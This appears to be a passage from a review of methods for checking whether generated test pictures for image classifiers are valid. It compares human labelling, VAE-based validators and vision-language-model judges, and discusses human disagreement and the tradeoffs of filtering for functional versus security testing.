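HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of these pictures, and 99% when they labelled 43%. These figures count every human label as correct, so in the first case all the errors were among the 80.5% that the program judged, and it was right on about 95% of those. On 1,574 pairs of small CIFAR-10 pictures, people had to label almost half to reach 96% accuracy, and the program was right on about 92% of the rest. Accepting every CIFAR-10 pair would have been right 80.7% of the time.

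For the power equipment, the VAE's reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with validity (0.02), while the best of the 13 measures reached a correlation of 0.78. Ghobari and colleagues think this is mainly because they reused a VAE design from earlier studies without adapting it to these photographs. A company could try other designs, but it would need labelled pictures and some expertise to tell whether they worked.

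Similarity to the original doesn't guarantee validity either. Merabishvili and colleagues screened their generated digits for similarity and classifier confidence before showing any to people, who still rejected many.

### Vision-language models as judges

A tester can check a picture's label directly by asking a vision-language model about it. *SafeFix* (2025) generates pictures for retraining a classifier and asks two such models whether each picture shows the intended change and whether the object still has its original label. It keeps a picture only if every answer is "yes". This check is simple, but a yes-or-no question that names the expected answer may encourage a model to agree, as it can with people.

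The judge Duan and colleagues use compares each new input with the original and its correct answer. People agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures it confirmed for VLTest, but with as few as 80.0% of those it confirmed for competing methods, so a judge that is accurate on one generator's pictures may be less accurate on another's. These percentages don't account for genuine failures that the judge wrongly discarded.

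How a tester asks the question can matter more than the choice of judge. *GenOlympiad* (2026) uses vision-language models for a related task, grading pictures from image generators. Its procedure agreed with the majority of three people on 348 of 365 questions. On 117 questions that required specific evidence from the picture, a judge agreed with people on 80 when it simply answered, and on 107 when the procedure first grounded the question in that evidence. Three different judges agreed with one another more than 96% of the time.

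Average agreement can hide unstable answers. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 vision-language models how literally a phrase was meant in a sentence, and told them to ignore any accompanying picture. Adding a picture still changed about 20% of their answers, whether or not it matched the sentence's meaning. Their agreement with people stayed at about 54% because the improvements and new mistakes cancelled out. Classifying idioms is quite different from checking a photograph of a digit, but the result is a reason not to rely on a single answer about a particular picture, even from a judge with good average agreement.

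People do not always agree on validity either. In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026), human assessors accepted between 60.2% and 75.9% of the generated tests, depending on the model the tests targeted. Their agreement was only 0.2 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no decision, this corresponds to two people giving the same answer about 60% of the time. Riccio and Tonella set aside 166 of their 1,080 pictures because assessors disagreed, and Ghobari and colleagues set aside about 13% of theirs. The published accuracy of a validator therefore often excludes the pictures that are hardest to judge.

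### Why failures need closer checking

A generator can produce almost entirely valid inputs and still cause many spurious failures. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that uses language and diffusion models to make new versions of photographs. People correctly classified 99.7% of a random sample of 300 generated pictures, but when shown 100 that the classifier under test got wrong, they considered only 82.7% valid.

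Searching for failures favors invalid pictures, since a classifier is much more likely to give an unexpected answer to a picture that has lost its original content. Suppose 10 of 1,000 generated pictures are invalid, and the classifier fails on all 10 and on 40 of the valid ones. Only 1% of the pictures are invalid, but 20% of the failures are. The validity rate for all generated pictures can therefore be much higher than the rate for the failures that a developer will investigate.

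A tester can therefore also save labour by checking only the failures. In the example, people would look at 50 pictures instead of 1,000. They would miss any invalid picture that the classifier happened to label as expected, but such a picture would not lead a developer to look for a nonexistent fault.

### What a filter discards

Accepting an invalid picture wastes a developer's time, while rejecting a valid one hides a failure. Which mistake is worse depends on the purpose of the test. Functional testing checks whether a system works under normal conditions, and security testing checks whether somebody can deliberately make it fail.

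Carefully calculated noise rarely occurs by accident, so Riccio and Tonella consider it more relevant to security testing. Vekariya and colleagues chose weather and lighting changes because they wanted functional tests. Removing pictures that a camera would never take is sensible for such tests.

A filter based on familiarity can still remove valid pictures. The validator usually learns from the same data as the classifier, so it is likely to reject pictures of conditions that the data lack. If a digit classifier will read forms printed on grey paper, the grey digits that DAIV rejected are among the most useful tests available. A tester can check for this problem by having people label a small random sample of the rejected pictures. Such a sample would have revealed it with DeepXplore's digits, because people agreed on 65 of the rejected ones and could read all of them.

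In security testing, such a filter can remove the failures that matter. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits on which people agreed. All 99 were legible and nearly all still showed a 5, so most of the rejected pictures were real failures. An attacker could submit any of them, and the classifier would process it even if it was unlike the training data. A security tester should therefore remove pictures whose label has changed, but keep those that a VAE merely rates as unusual.

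But if the validator is part of the finished system, testers could leave rejected pictures out of the classifier's tests, because the classifier would never receive them. Dola and colleagues suggest such a design, in which a validator examines every input first, passes familiar ones to the classifier and returns an error for the rest. Testers would have to test the validator separately, on a much wider range of inputs. The system would fail if the validator rejected a legible 5 on grey paper or let through an altered 5 that the classifier reads as a 3.
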